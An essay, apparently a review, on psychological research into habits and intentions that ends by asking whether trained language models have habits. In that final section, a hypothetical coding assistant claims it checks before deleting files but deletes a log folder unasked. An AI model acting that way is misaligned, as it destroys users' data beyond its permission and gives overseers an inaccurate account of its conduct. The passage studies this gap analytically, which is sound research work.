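### Could something other than lost cues explain the results?

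Students who rarely exercised at their old university could hardly exercise much less at the new one. If the new setting made exercise harder for everybody, frequent exercisers would show a larger drop even if cues played no part. This could explain why exercise fell more after the move among students with strong habits, but it less easily explains why their intentions then became better predictors.

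The measure of company has a separate problem, because giving up an act could itself produce the apparent change of context that was supposed to explain giving it up. Students scored 0 for company if they never did the act, 1 if they did it alone and 3 if they usually had company. The measure of change was the difference between a student's scores at the two universities. A student who had always read the paper with friends and then stopped reading it would go from 3 to 0, the largest possible change. The newspaper result for company included all 115 students, so it probably has this problem.

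The measure of roommates' behavior avoids the problem and provides some of the better evidence that cues matter. Students' reading habits weakened whether their roommates had started or stopped reading the paper. If roommates mattered only because they made reading easier or more pleasant, students should have read more when their roommates started reading it.

Wood and colleagues also checked whether the transfer disrupted habits by changing what students wanted. Students' intentions shifted more when their context changed, but this effect was no larger among students with strong habits than among those with weak ones. The researchers also found little sign that students who wanted to drop a habit had chosen settings that would help them do so. The only significant result was for where students exercised, and it was in the opposite direction. Among students with strong habits, those who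 more firmly intended to exercise were more likely to change where they exercised.

However, the students rated their new intentions and reported their new behavior on the same questionnaire. If people partly infer their intentions from what they do, a student who had stopped exercising might say that she didn't intend to exercise. Intentions would then seem to guide behavior after a change of context, even though they were partly based on that behavior.

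The researchers also measured changes in students' general lifestyle and in what they did just before the act, but neither made a difference to their habits. They collected data on breakfast too, but couldn't identify what prompted it. They suspected the time of day, which they hadn't measured. Habits may well depend on particular cues that researchers have to discover for each act. But if researchers can set aside every cue that has no effect, it is hard to see what result would count against the theory. The study is moderate evidence that a new setting can disrupt a strong habit, and weaker evidence that intentions then guide what people do.

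### A prepaid bus ticket

A setting can also change while people stay where they are. In 1994 the University of Giessen in Germany added 39 marks (about $23) to each semester's fees and gave every student a ticket for unlimited bus travel in return. Bamberg, Ajzen and Schmidt, in *Choice of Travel Mode in the Theory of Planned Behavior*, surveyed students two months before the ticket was introduced and again a year later. They asked how often students had used each kind of transport in the past semester, what they intended to use next time, and how they had reached campus that day.

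Among the 578 students in the main analysis, the share who came by bus rose from 15 to 30 percent according to the paper's tables, or to 36 percent according to its text. In the corresponding analysis of car use, the share who drove fell from 46 to 31 percent.

Before the ticket, attitudes, norms, perceived control and intentions explained 47 percent of the variance in bus use, and adding past bus use raised this to 64 percent. The same factors still explained 47 percent when they were measured again in the second survey, but adding bus use from before the ticket did not improve the prediction.

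The simple correlations show the same thing. The figures for intention use one of the study's two questions about it.

| | Before the ticket | After the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Past bus use with bus use that day | .70 | .40 |
| Intention with bus use that day | .69 | .71 |
| Past bus use with intention | .69 | .45 |

Applying the two-predictor formula to these correlations gives past bus use a coefficient of .43 before the ticket and .10 afterwards. The coefficient for intention rises from .40 to .66.

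But the comparison was uneven, because in the second survey the measure of past behavior was a year old, while students had stated their intentions that day. Past behavior would have lost some of its predictive power in a year even if nothing had changed. The passage of time probably doesn't explain most of that loss, though, because how often students cycled, which the ticket hardly affected, correlated .76 from one survey to the next, compared with .50 for how often they took the bus. The study had no comparison group of students without a ticket, but the researchers knew of no other event that could explain the changes.

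### Why the researchers credited reasoned action

Bamberg and colleagues argue that past behavior predicts later behavior only while its causes stay the same. The ticket made students view the bus more favorably, feel more strongly that others wanted them to take it, and feel more able to do so. Their intentions to take the bus also grew stronger, and more of them took it. The researchers think students must have been paying some attention to their routine to notice that the ticket was relevant to it. They compare this to shaking hands at a party. People do it without thinking, but someone who has just spilled a drink on her hand will hold back and apologize.

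They also tested habit directly by asking students to choose quickly how they would travel on ten leisure trips, such as going to a lake or the movies. In the second survey, how often students had taken the bus that semester again predicted how they traveled that day, even after accounting for their intentions. The coefficient was .31 with or without the habit score in the model. For driving, adding the habit score reduced the coefficient from .28 to .13. The researchers acknowledge that these quick answers may measure a general intention rather than a habit. Most of the questions were also about trips to places other than campus, and students who habitually drive to campus may not habitually drive elsewhere.

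Wood and colleagues treat the same study as an example of a disrupted habit. But the ticket made bus rides cheaper and left most of the cues for driving in place, such as the keys by a student's door and the car outside. If those cues controlled her daily driving, lower fares should have made little difference. The fall in driving therefore fits reasoned action better than it fits a strong version of habit theory, in which people with settled routines hardly respond to new information.

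The result is less damaging to a weaker version of habit theory. The number of students who drove fell by about a third after the ticket was introduced, and some of those who still drove may have done so out of habit. Bamberg and colleagues did not report whether students with the strongest driving habits were less likely to switch, as habit theory predicts. If most of the students who switched had driven only occasionally, both theories could be right.

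### People who move house

Wood and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which about 36 percent of people's accounts of successful attempts to change their lives involved moving to a new place, compared with 13 percent of accounts of failed attempts. Moving may not have caused the success, since people determined enough to move may also have been determined enough to change without moving.

According to the habit discontinuity hypothesis, habits are easier to change when people move. Verplanken, Walker and colleagues, in *Context change and travel mode choice*, combined it with the idea that people act on their values more when something brings those values to mind. When a move interrupts people's usual way of traveling, they have to think about how to travel, and those who care about the environment may take it into account.

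Their 2008 study surveyed 433 employees of an English university. Among those with strong environmental views, people who had moved house in the past year drove less than people who had not. Thomas, Poortinga and Sautkina (2016) tested the same idea in *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change*, using survey data from 18,053 UK commuters. The table shows a model's estimates of the chance that someone usually drove to work alone, adjusted for age, sex, income, social class and whether they lived in a town.

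| Time at current address | Weaker environmental attitudes | Stronger environmental attitudes | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 47% | 13 |
| 12 months | 63% | 55% | 8 |
| 10 years | 66% | 61% | 5 |

Thomas and colleagues conclude that environmental attitudes predict how people travel only soon after a move, but by their own estimates a gap of five percentage points remains after ten years. They also describe a sharp change in the first months, but their model would tend to produce one whatever the cause. It uses the logarithm of time at the address, so going from one month to ten months counts about as much as going from one year to ten years. The gap appears to narrow over time, but the data are weaker evidence of how fast.

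The survey didn't measure habits or record how people had traveled before they moved. People who moved recently may differ from settled residents in ways the model doesn't account for. For example, environmentally minded renters in cities may move often and have nowhere to park.

An experiment can remove some of this uncertainty, because researchers decide who receives encouragement to change. Verplanken and Roy ran one with householders in 2016, testing a program to promote sustainable behavior. *Habit Discontinuity and Student Travel Mode Choice* (Haggar, Whitmarsh and Skippon, 2019) reports that the program was somewhat more effective among people who had recently moved. But Verplanken and Roy could not decide who moved, so something else about the movers may have made them more responsive.

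### Did movers already plan to change?

Haggar and colleagues followed 250 British students, of whom 153 moved house between academic years. The students answered questions in May or June and again in October or November, when most of the movers had already moved. When movers changed how they traveled to university, they rated the new way as more automatic than before. Those who switched between public transport and walking or cycling also rated the old way as less automatic.

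Moving was associated with more walking and cycling, but the plans students had stated beforehand accounted for the whole association. Their general values, and how much they thought their household life had changed, did not help explain it. The move may therefore have allowed students to carry out plans that habit had prevented, which would fit habit theory well. It doesn't seem to have made them reconsider how they wanted to travel.

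The plans may also simply have reflected where the movers knew they would live. Three quarters of them had already signed a lease when they answered the first questionnaire, and a student who knew that her next house was near campus had good reason to expect to walk. Haggar and colleagues controlled for the change in straight-line distance, but that measure doesn't account for hills, busy roads or the nearest bus stop. Also, 73 percent of the students already walked or cycled, so few had a driving habit to break.

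### A new address brings new options

How moving house changes people's driving depends heavily on where they move. Whitmarsh, Mitev and colleagues (2025), in *"Moments of Change" and Low-Carbon Behaviors*, reviewed 130 articles, 44 of them on house moves. Driving fell after a move more often than it rose, probably because more of the people studied had moved to places with better transport connections. In studies in New Zealand and Shanghai, people who moved to the edge of a city drove more.

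Studies of office moves also found that driving can fall or rise, depending on the new location. In Munich, almost a third of employees drove less after their office moved to a central or urban location, while moves from the center to the outskirts increased car use by 25 percent. Whitmarsh and colleagues also describe American students who drove less while living abroad and returned to their old ways of traveling when they came home. Familiar cues may have revived their old habits, or the students may have needed a car again.

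This is consistent with habit theory, because people who have to decide afresh will consider whether there is a bus. But a change in how people travel after a move is not, by itself, evidence that the move broke a habit. O'Driscoll (2025) points out that people may choose where to live partly by how they like to travel, and proposes taking their reasons for moving into account. Someone who moves next to a station because she is tired of driving changed her intention before she moved. Panter and Kienast-von Einem (2025) write in *Understanding the mechanisms by which residential relocation affects changes in cycling* that how moves affect cycling is still not well understood.

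Employees seldom choose where their employer moves, so office moves reduce this problem. In *Old habits die hard* (2015), Thomas and colleagues followed staff of the environmental charity WWF in the UK through an office move. The staff rated how automatic their way of commuting was before the move, and again one week and four weeks after it. On average, it felt less automatic after the move, even to people who still traveled the same way. Among those who changed how they traveled, the old habit gradually weakened while the new one grew.

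New travel options can explain why someone switches from driving to the train, but they can't easily explain why someone who still takes the train finds it less automatic. A new route, with different stops and a different walk at the end, would have that effect if the old surroundings had been prompting part of the journey. But the evidence is only self-reported automaticity, which doesn't show that the old surroundings could have made anyone travel in a way they no longer wanted to. Testing that requires an experiment that changes the setting and what people want separately, as one with stale popcorn did.

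## Do habits continue when people no longer want the result?

Moving house changes the cues around people, but it often also changes what they want. Researchers can test whether the cues or the wants control an act by keeping the cues the same and changing only what the person wants. Suppose someone eats nuts from a bowl on her desk every afternoon, and one day the nuts are stale. If she notices the taste, dislikes it and keeps reaching into the bowl, she probably isn't eating for the taste.

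### How the devaluation test works

Psychologists call this kind of experiment a devaluation test, and they first used it with animals. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams, in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea, so that the animals came to dislike the reward. When they went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, animals with moderate training pressed less. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), rats with much longer training keep pressing for food they no longer want.

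The lever must deliver no food in the last step. If it still did, a rat could learn during the test that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and it would stop pressing regardless of what had controlled its pressing before. Without food, the rat can stop only by using what it already knows: that the lever brings this food and that the food is now unpleasant. A rat that keeps pressing is failing to use at least one of those facts.

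Continuing to press after no longer wanting the outcome is a clearer sign of habit than anything in the questionnaire studies, because desire for the outcome can't explain it. If the context prompts the act, people should keep doing it at least for a while after the desire has gone.

However, De Wit and colleagues point out that behavior alone can't show whether an animal or a person continues in this test because a habit is strong or because they are bad at taking the outcome into account. Someone who has forgotten which of two buttons brings the snack she is sick of will keep pressing it, however weak her habit.

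### Stale popcorn at the cinema

Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, ran a version of the test at a campus cinema. They told 98 moviegoers that the study was about interest in movies, and gave each of them a bottle of water and a box of popcorn. The popcorn was either an hour old or a week old, assigned at random. After 15 minutes of trailers, the researchers collected the boxes and weighed what was left. Another 60 people got the same popcorn while watching music videos in a campus meeting room.

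Afterwards, participants rated the popcorn and said how often they ate popcorn in movie theaters, which was the measure of habit. On a scale from 1 to 7, the fresh popcorn averaged 3.6 and the stale popcorn 2.7. People who often ate popcorn at the movies disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did.

In a second experiment, 89 people watched trailers in the cinema while holding their boxes by a handle, which left only one hand free for eating. Some ate with their usual hand and the rest with the other.

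The table shows how much less of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale, in percentage points. The margins are approximate 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 30 ± 14 | 20 ± 8 | 10 ± 14 |
| Meeting room | 11 ± 12 | 17 ± 8 | 23 ± 15 |
| Cinema, usual hand | 12 ± 12 | 1 ± 6 | −9 ± 11 |
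| Cinema, other hand | 0 ± 4 | 6 ± 6 | 13 ± 13 |

In both experiments, staleness made no significant difference to how much people with strong habits ate in the cinema when they used their usual hand. In the meeting room, people with strong habits ate much less of the stale popcorn than the fresh. Neal and colleagues conclude that the cinema prompted habitual eaters to eat whether or not they liked the food, and that an unfamiliar setting or using the other hand let them regain control over their eating.

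The first experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. For people with strong habits in the cinema, the margin of error runs from eating 4 points more of the stale popcorn than the fresh to eating 24 points less, so staleness may have put them off a good deal. The effect of staleness on people with strong habits was about 13 points larger in the meeting room than in the cinema, but with margins this wide, that difference is not significant. The overall test was just significant (*p* = .043), but that result came more from people with weak habits. Staleness put them off more in the cinema than in the meeting room, which habit theory doesn't predict. The cinema and meeting room groups also joined the study in different ways, one just before a movie and the other through flyers.

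The second experiment is more convincing. Among people with strong habits, the effect of staleness differed by about 22 points between the two hands, which is significant by the same calculation (*p* ≈ .01). Everyone was in the cinema, and people remembered the trailers about equally well whichever hand they used, so the awkward hand doesn't seem to have worked by distracting them from the screen.

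Neal and colleagues also say in their abstract that hunger and liking had minimal influence on habitual eaters. If so, the link between these motives and how much people ate should have been weaker among those with stronger habits. They found no such interaction in either experiment, and they read this as evidence that habit works independently of motives. But it means that people who liked the popcorn more ate more of it, with no detectable difference in this link between people with strong habits and people with weak ones. These tests combined the conditions where habits should operate with those where they should not, so they can't show whether hunger and liking mattered less when habits were operating.

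### Does more practice have the same effect?

People who often eat popcorn at the movies may differ from other people in many ways besides habit. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding how much each person practices an act.

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, reported the first success in producing a habit in people this way. As de Wit and colleagues describe it, participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for two snacks, each with its own pattern on the screen. One group of 16 practiced on one day, and another of 15 practiced much more over three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and went back to the keys. People with one day of practice pressed less for that snack, and people with three days of practice cut back by a smaller amount. The posterior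 putamen, a region deep in the brain that researchers associate with habits in animals, also became more active as practice continued.

Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce a habit by adding practice.

| Participants | Act | Practice compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
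| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Researchers removed one earpiece |
| 43 | Press a key to win coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Two of the four coins now cost points |
| 64 | Press a key for candy or corn chips | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| 51 | Press a key for candy or popcorn | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses | People ate as much of one snack as they wanted |

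In all five experiments, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value, and this drop was not significantly smaller in people with more practice. In the shock experiment, people cut their responses by an average of 74 percent for the wrist disconnected from the shocks and 2 percent for the wrist still connected. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of practice (*p* = .062), but the group with the most practice adjusted its responses no less than the group with the least.

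The last two experiments copied Tricomi and colleagues' procedure with larger groups. In the first, at New York University, people with one day of practice pressed 0.24 fewer times a second for the unwanted snack and 0.42 more times a second for the other, a gap of 0.66. After three days the gap was 0.84, so more practice seems to have made people slightly more sensitive to what they wanted. In the second, in Amsterdam, the two gaps were almost identical (1.41 and 1.39).

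But many people kept pressing for a snack they no longer wanted. The New York participants seem to have pressed about three times a second during training, judging by the total number of presses, so a drop of 0.24 or 0.40 left most of the pressing in place. Long practice can't explain this, because it also happened in the group that practiced for only 16 minutes. There was no penalty for pressing, and the instructions said that people could press as often as they liked, so some may have carried on just for something to do.

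De Wit and colleagues suggest several reasons why Tricomi and colleagues' result didn't recur. The original study used a scanner, which was noisy and perhaps stressful, and this could have made people less reflective. People in that study were also told only on the first day that they could stop pressing when they wanted no more of a snack. The group with one day of practice heard this just before the test, but the other group had heard it two days earlier, so forgetting could partly explain the original result. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) cites two later studies, by other researchers, that also failed to find an effect of extended practice.

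### Practice outside the laboratory

Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, ranging from 18 to 254. Someone who has eaten popcorn at the movies since childhood has had far more practice than anyone in these experiments, all in one kind of place.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* trained people in daily life with a phone game. With longer training, players became less sensitive to drops in the reward's value, as habit theory predicts. But more engaged players were more likely to stay sensitive to these drops, even though they got more practice and more rewards. So repetition seems to matter, but how people approach the task can outweigh it.

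Phones and other devices can also record everyday acts for months without relying on people's memory. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* used data from two toothbrushing programs to predict whether people would brush the next day. A model that calculated how strong each person's habit had become did better than one based on survey answers, but no better than simple summaries of how often the person had brushed before. Here too, past behavior predicted more than what people reported about themselves.

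Regular timing may help predict whether people continue a behavior, beyond how often they do it. In *Identifying App-Based Meditation Habits and the Associated Mental Health Benefits*, people who used a meditation app at similar times on consecutive days were more likely to keep using it, even after the researchers controlled for how often and how long they had used it. The time of day could have cued a habit, but a predictable work schedule could also explain both the regular timing and the continued use. Neither of these studies made people stop wanting the result, so they can't show whether people would have continued anyway.

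### When there is no time to think

Practice may build habits that people can usually suppress. If a habit prepares a response faster than people can decide what to do, the habit should affect what they do when they have to act before they finish deciding.

Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* outlines the experiment. People learned to press a different key for each of four pictures. One group practiced for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other practiced only until they knew the keys, about 40 trials. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures, and everyone learned the new rule.

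In the test, people heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the last one. The researchers varied how long before that tone the picture appeared to control how much time people had to prepare. When people had little time, the group with more practice pressed the old key more often than the other group. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ.

People in this experiment knew the new rule and had every reason to follow it, so their old key presses look like a habit they did not want to act on. Rafei and colleagues list several replications of the basic pattern, in which old responses appear when people have little time and become less common when they have more. But this experiment is not a devaluation test, because the old key became wrong, whereas in the popcorn study the outcome of the old act became unpleasant.

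De Wit and colleagues may still have found so little evidence of habits because their participants had enough time to override them. In the shock experiment, for example, people had 750 milliseconds to press the pedal, while in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment practice made no difference after 600 milliseconds. Rafei and colleagues tested whether less time would reveal habits. They gave two groups the same 1,440 training trials over six days, in which participants helped a character called Sam, who liked nature and meeting people, to contact four organizations by phone or by bike. Then 28 people learned that two organizations had switched from one method to the other. Another 29 learned that Sam was now bored with either nature or meeting people, so they should stop contacting the organizations that offered it. Everyone had between 200 and 1,400 milliseconds to prepare each response.

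The group that had to switch methods showed the expected effect of habit. With less than half a second to respond, people were right on 89 percent of the unchanged trials and 64 percent of the changed ones. With more than 1.1 seconds, the 25-point gap shrank to about 8 points.

The group that had to stop contacting some organizations held back on about 83 percent of the trials where they should have, even with less than half a second to respond. They pressed for the unwanted outcome slightly more often when they had more time, mostly because two participants did the opposite of what the instructions said. Rafei and colleagues then calculated a score for habitual responding that compares presses for wanted and unwanted outcomes. With more time, this score fell by only about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.41 in the other group.

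So time pressure makes it hard to replace one practiced response with another, but it doesn't seem to make people act when they have decided not to. But the two groups were separate samples, and neither had a comparison group with little practice, so some of the errors may have come from rushing. Rafei and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Du and Haith in which people made practiced responses they were trying to withhold, but only for associations they had before the experiment, such as A with 1 and B with 2. Years of practice may therefore make a response hard to withhold in a way that a few days of practice can't.

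Other researchers are trying to reveal habits without a strict deadline. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version and 30 percent in another, and they have not tested whether the task predicts habits in real life.

### Could another goal explain it?

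Psychologists also disagree about what a failed devaluation test means. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue that cues such as a place, a time of day or the previous step in a sequence trigger habits without activating a goal. They draw on research on animals, the brain and everyday behavior.

Some of the best support for this view comes from brain research. De Wit and colleagues report that damage to different parts of a rat's brain can affect habitual behavior separately from goal-directed behavior. People with stronger connections between the posterior putamen and an area that prepares movement responded more often for worthless outcomes. People with stronger connections between two other regions, which researchers link to goals, did so less often. If habits were just goals that people pursue without noticing, there would be less reason to expect two separable systems.

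Critics reply that people nearly always have more than one reason for what they do, and that a devaluation test removes only the reason the researcher had in mind. De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, suggests that for regular popcorn eaters, a movie may feel incomplete without popcorn. If so, they would eat stale popcorn to get the full cinema experience, a reason they would not have in a meeting room. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* makes a similar objection to devaluing a food by letting people eat their fill of it. A person who is full of popcorn may still enjoy its smell or how it feels in her mouth, or may want something to do.

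The cinema-experience explanation fits the first popcorn experiment well but the second less well. People who ate with their other hand were also at the cinema, and popcorn was as much a part of their evening. A critic could reply that the experience is worth either a bad taste or an awkward hand, but not both. That is possible, but nobody predicted it in advance, and if critics can always add another goal afterwards, no result could count against their explanation.

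People may also continue because the devaluation didn't work. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that when researchers fail to make the outcome unwanted, they mistake goal-directed acts for habits. Rafei and colleagues didn't check whether participants had stopped valuing the outcome that bored Sam. They found that people's knowledge of which organization offered what fell from 93 to 79 percent correct over the six days, and that people who knew less tended to make more errors that looked like habits. A participant who sends Sam to meet people because she thinks he is going to the countryside is pursuing a goal with wrong information.

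Two other findings also suggest that devaluation tests with people mainly measure how well someone uses information about outcomes, and much less how strong their habits are. In a study of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder that de Wit and colleagues describe, those who knew less about which response led to which outcome did worse on a devaluation test, while their knowledge of which response went with which signal made no difference. Other studies measured how much people plan ahead when they learn and how much they just repeat whatever was rewarded before. People who planned more did better on devaluation tests, but the tendency to repeat rewarded choices was unrelated to their scores.

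The time-pressure results are harder for critics to explain, because the researchers gave people the goal and made sure they knew the new rule. A critic could still say that someone who presses the old key wants to be right but is using outdated information. Rafei and colleagues cite a goal-directed account of this kind, in which practice matters because it makes the old information come to mind faster.

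An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by measuring people's other goals first. Researchers could ask moviegoers how much popcorn adds to a movie before giving them any. If De Houwer's explanation is right, people who say it adds a lot should eat stale popcorn even if they rarely buy popcorn. Among people who give the same answer, how often they have eaten popcorn before should make no difference. If Wood and colleagues are right, frequency should still matter.

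A stricter test would assign people at random to long or short practice, pay them to stop, and confirm that both groups know about the payment and want it equally. Habit theory predicts that the group with more practice will slip more often when the usual cue appears while they are distracted. If both groups slip equally often, goals and information would be enough to explain the behavior. The experiments by de Wit and colleagues come close to this design, and their results support the critics. But their participants practiced for a few days at most and had little to distract them.

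### What lets people override a habit?

People need very little time to override a habit. In Hardwick and colleagues' experiment, 600 milliseconds was enough for people to do this as well after 4,000 trials of practice as after 40. Most everyday habits leave much more time than that. Someone eating popcorn through 15 minutes of trailers could stop at any point, so if habit keeps her eating, it must be because she isn't thinking about whether to continue.

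That makes attention more important outside the laboratory. Eating with the wrong hand may have interrupted the habit because it made people notice what they were doing. De Wit and colleagues suggest that experiments may need to distract people, or give them a second task, before habits from practice will show. Stress might also weaken control, though perhaps not reliably. They cite one study in which stress made people respond more for worthless outcomes, but *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control after acute stress* found no such effect.

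People also need a reason to check whether the act is still worth doing. In the shock, noise and coin experiments, the researchers told participants what had changed and asked them to respond accordingly, and most did so easily, however much they had practiced. Nobody told the moviegoers that the popcorn might be stale, and nobody asked what they thought of it until they had eaten. The woman with the bowl of nuts would probably stop eating if a colleague asked her whether they were any good.

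*Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes experiments with if-then plans, in which people decide in advance what they will do when they meet a particular cue. In a devaluation test, a plan tied to the cue ("if I see this picture, I will not press") reduced unwanted responses more than a plan that mentioned only the outcome. In another study, if-then plans disrupted a response that people had practiced for five days in the laboratory, but they did not break smoking habits.

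Smoking may be harder to stop than pressing a key for an unwanted snack because the habit is older, but also because a smoker who has decided to quit usually still enjoys cigarettes. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* argues that the appeal of an immediate reward still matters after a bad habit is well established. A smoker who fails to quit may be acting out of habit, or she may have considered whether she wanted a cigarette and found that she did.

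## What would count as a habit in a trained language model?

Suppose an AI coding assistant says, when asked, that it always checks with the user before deleting files. While tidying a project, it deletes a folder of old logs without checking. Its training may have included thousands of tidying jobs that led to deletion, so tidying may now prompt it to delete files, much as the cinema seemed to prompt regular popcorn eaters to eat. But the assistant may also have misread the request, or its answer about checking may be unrelated to how it handles files.

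Researchers can use methods from studies of people to choose between these explanations, but they have to adapt those methods because a language model mostly learns at one time and acts at another.

### How training shapes responses

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It gives each possible next piece a probability, based on the text so far and billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece across a huge amount of Internet text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next piece more probable. Fine-tuning continues this with a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions or records of completed software jobs. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and the program makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people's judgments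 or an automatic check, such as whether the model's code runs.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether pretraining leaves traces in tasks that have nothing to do with predicting Internet text. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks, such as decoding messages in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. Each message has one correct answer, so how ordinary the answer sounds shouldn't matter, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words. In one message, it turned the odd name "Annathon" into "Annabeth".

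McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which makes the probability of an answer given a message proportional to

*P*(message | answer) × *P*(answer)

The first term measures how well the message fits the answer, and the second measures how common the answer is in general. If the model could decode perfectly, the first term would be zero for every wrong answer and the second wouldn't matter. Suppose instead, with invented figures, that the fit is .8 for the correct name and .2 for a wrong name that is ten times as common. Multiplying the terms gives a ratio of .8 to 2, so the wrong name scores higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, not that it does.

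They also found that GPT-4 decoded messages much better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 2. The two shifts are equally complex, but the shift of 13 is about 60 times as common online. This result is weaker evidence of anything like a habit, because someone who has rarely done a task may be bad at it. "Annabeth" is more like the commuter who drives to her old office, since a familiar response replaced the one the task called for.

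### How far does the comparison with people go?

The habit hypothesis treats repetition in training as practice. Both make a response more likely in the situations where it has occurred, but a person practices by doing something herself, whereas in pretraining and most fine-tuning the model learns to reproduce what others wrote. Reinforcement learning is closer to practice because it strengthens the model's own responses. Developers usually don't change the weights after training, so an assistant that deletes files every day for a year has no stronger tendency to delete them at the end than at the start.

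Repetition in training may also affect models differently from how practice affects people. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compared models trained repeatedly on the same solutions to math problems with models trained on them once. The two were about equally accurate at first, but after a further round of ordinary instruction training, the repeatedly trained model lost 9.6 percentage points more accuracy than the other. Human habits are supposed to resist change, but here repetition made what the model had learned easier to disrupt. The study measured accuracy rather than a tendency to act, so it doesn't rule out that repetition strengthens other responses.

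For a language model, the equivalent of a stable context is an input that resembles its training inputs. Researchers can ask a person whether she usually does something in the same place, but they often can't see what a company trained its model on. They also have to decide which resemblances matter, because a request to tidy a museum's image archive may use new words and still call for the same steps as a software job. McCoy and colleagues used Internet text to estimate how common tasks were, which is reasonable for ciphers but would miss a company's private fine-tuning data.

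A model's professed value takes the place of a person's stated intention, which is probably the weakest match. A person can form a new intention, but a model's professed value is itself a trained response. If its training included many conversations in which an assistant says that it checks before deleting, a question about deletion may prompt the model to say the same, just as a tidying job prompts it to delete. What the model says and what it does could then come from two separate dispositions. A model without a record of its earlier runs also can't base its answer on what it remembers doing, as people may.

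Professed values are also often general, so Fishbein and Ajzen's reply to Wicker applies to them. To predict what the assistant will do with a log folder, asking it about deleting that folder should work better than asking whether it respects users' wishes.

Written reasoning serves as a language model's form of deliberation. It lets the model state the goal and compare options before acting, but the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the earlier tests with o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. o1 did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher task still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely.

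o1 also tended to write more reasoning when the correct answer was unlikely. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words as accurately as from the first letters (99.9 and 100 percent), but used far more reasoning to do it. This might be the cost of overriding a familiar response, as when people need more time to press a new key, or the unusual version might just take more steps. McCoy and colleagues suggest that likely text may influence o1 while it writes its reasoning, while it chooses between lines of reasoning, or both.

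An answer without written reasoning is not necessarily automatic either. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) studied how an item's earlier appearance in a prompt affects a model's response when the item is repeated. In instruction-tuned models, the earlier appearance helped less the further back it was, and in the larger ones it eventually interfered. The paper takes this as a sign that these models re-evaluate the item in its context. Models with only pretraining seemed to process repeated items more automatically.

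### Why earlier runs predict later ones

Studies of people test whether past behavior predicts later behavior after controlling for intention. The same regression would show almost nothing about whether a language model has habits. If the weights and the prompt stay the same, each run is a new draw from the same probability distribution. Earlier outputs predict later ones because they reflect that distribution, not because they affect the later outputs.

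Suppose that an assistant asks before deleting with probability .9 in half of a large set of jobs and .3 in the other half (invented figures). These probabilities have a variance of .09, and chance adds an average of .15 to the variance of a single run. If researchers run each job twice, the two sets of results correlate at .09 / (.09 + .15) = .38. If they compare the average of 20 runs with the average of 20 more, the chance part shrinks to .15 / 20 and the correlation rises to .92. The correlation is higher because averaging measures the assistant's probabilities more precisely, not because the assistant has formed a habit.

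Controlling for stated values doesn't help. If researchers measure each job's probability almost perfectly with a very large number of earlier runs, what the assistant says about asking can add almost nothing, because it is connected to the later runs only through those probabilities. Its coefficient will be close to zero, like that of an intention that only restates past behavior. This would happen even if the assistant consulted its values in every run and always acted on them.

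Consistency across runs is therefore poor evidence of habit. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), agents built on GPT-5 and o3 started projects in all six of their runs, while agents built on an Opus model turned to philosophy in all three. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, ran 18 models three times each on 86 everyday tasks and scored 23 tendencies, such as when an agent asks the user questions. A model's profile from half of the tasks matched its profile from the other half 90 percent of the time. Despite its name, the benchmark measures stable tendencies, which look more like personality traits than habits when they appear across many kinds of task.

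Within a single run, a model's earlier actions can affect its later ones, because the record of them becomes part of its input. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a very small model that tried to save a file, got an error, and made exactly the same call four more times. This is probably closer to copying than to habit, since the repetition came from the text in its input. Notes that a product saves between sessions could have a similar effect.

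### What the habit hypothesis predicts

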